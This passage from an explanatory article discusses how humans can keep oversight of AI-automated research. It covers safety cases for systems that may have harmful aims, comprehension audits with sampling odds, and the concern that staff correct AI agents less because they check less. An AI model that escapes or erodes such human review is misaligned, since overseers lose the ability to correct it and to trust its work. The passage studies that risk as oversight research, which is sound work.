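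This is a better time to ask because nobody has to diagnose a fault while thousands of agents keep working, and a reviewer who doesn't understand the argument can ask for a clearer one. Companies still face commercial pressure, but a company loses less by waiting if its rivals have to meet the same requirement.

A safety case is difficult to make because it has to predict what a model will be able to do once trained. OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August because of evidence that emerged after work on the model had begun. A safety case would therefore need to state which findings should stop the run, and somebody would have to keep looking for them. Bodkin and colleagues note that researchers have outlined how to argue that a company can safely use a powerful AI system that may have harmful aims, but that nobody has yet demonstrated a complete case. If agents write most of the argument,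 people also have to understand it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* to check whether people understand research while it is under way. An auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and questions the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Those being questioned may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer. They get little notice, so they can't learn the material just for the meeting. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can do that fully.

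If it turns out that no one understands important parts of the work, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on that work until someone does. Repeated failures would suspend the team's right to release its work and force the company to withdraw earlier releases.

Auditors can't examine everything, so the number of audits matters. If a fraction *f* of all projects would fail, and auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

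*1 − (1 − f)^n*

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and auditors would need 90 to reach 99%. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to look for warning signs as well, such as large changes that nobody commented on.

An audit of this kind would show whether people can judge the work, but explaining a system is easier than running it. To find out whether its staff could continue without agents, a company would have to let them try, perhaps for a week on a real project.

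### Will human supervision keep pace?

OpenAI wants its future automated researcher to work under human supervision and hopes such systems will also speed up safety research. Some programming already works this way, with people choosing the goals and AI doing the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code and found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The head of a large laboratory doesn't follow every experiment either, but can ask the person who ran one to explain it, and that person has usually understood it.

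Anthropic also reports that its staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often for a year, even on the hardest tasks. The company treats this as a sign that Claude's code works, and it may be right, but staff would also step in less often if they had stopped checking so closely. Anthropic could test which explanation is correct by planting errors in Claude's work and counting how many its researchers catch, as it did with dangerous commands in its test of approval requests.

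Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm people long before AI produces anything that experts can't understand. Anthropic predicted in June that human review would become the bottleneck if it could not keep up with Claude, and The Next Web reports that this has already happened at the company. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Clark sees the work from the inside, but Anthropic benefits when people believe its models are improving quickly. OpenAI says it cannot assume that progress in safety will keep up, and does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

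The two sides disagree mainly about what companies will do when people can't keep up, and less about how fast people can read. If nothing could enter a training run until somebody understood it, supervision would keep pace because research would slow to the reviewers' speed. The company that He and colleagues studied could also have waited for reviewers, but it let about a third of its changes through without a human reviewer. Its target was based on the number of merged changes, so a change counted the same whether or not anyone had read it.
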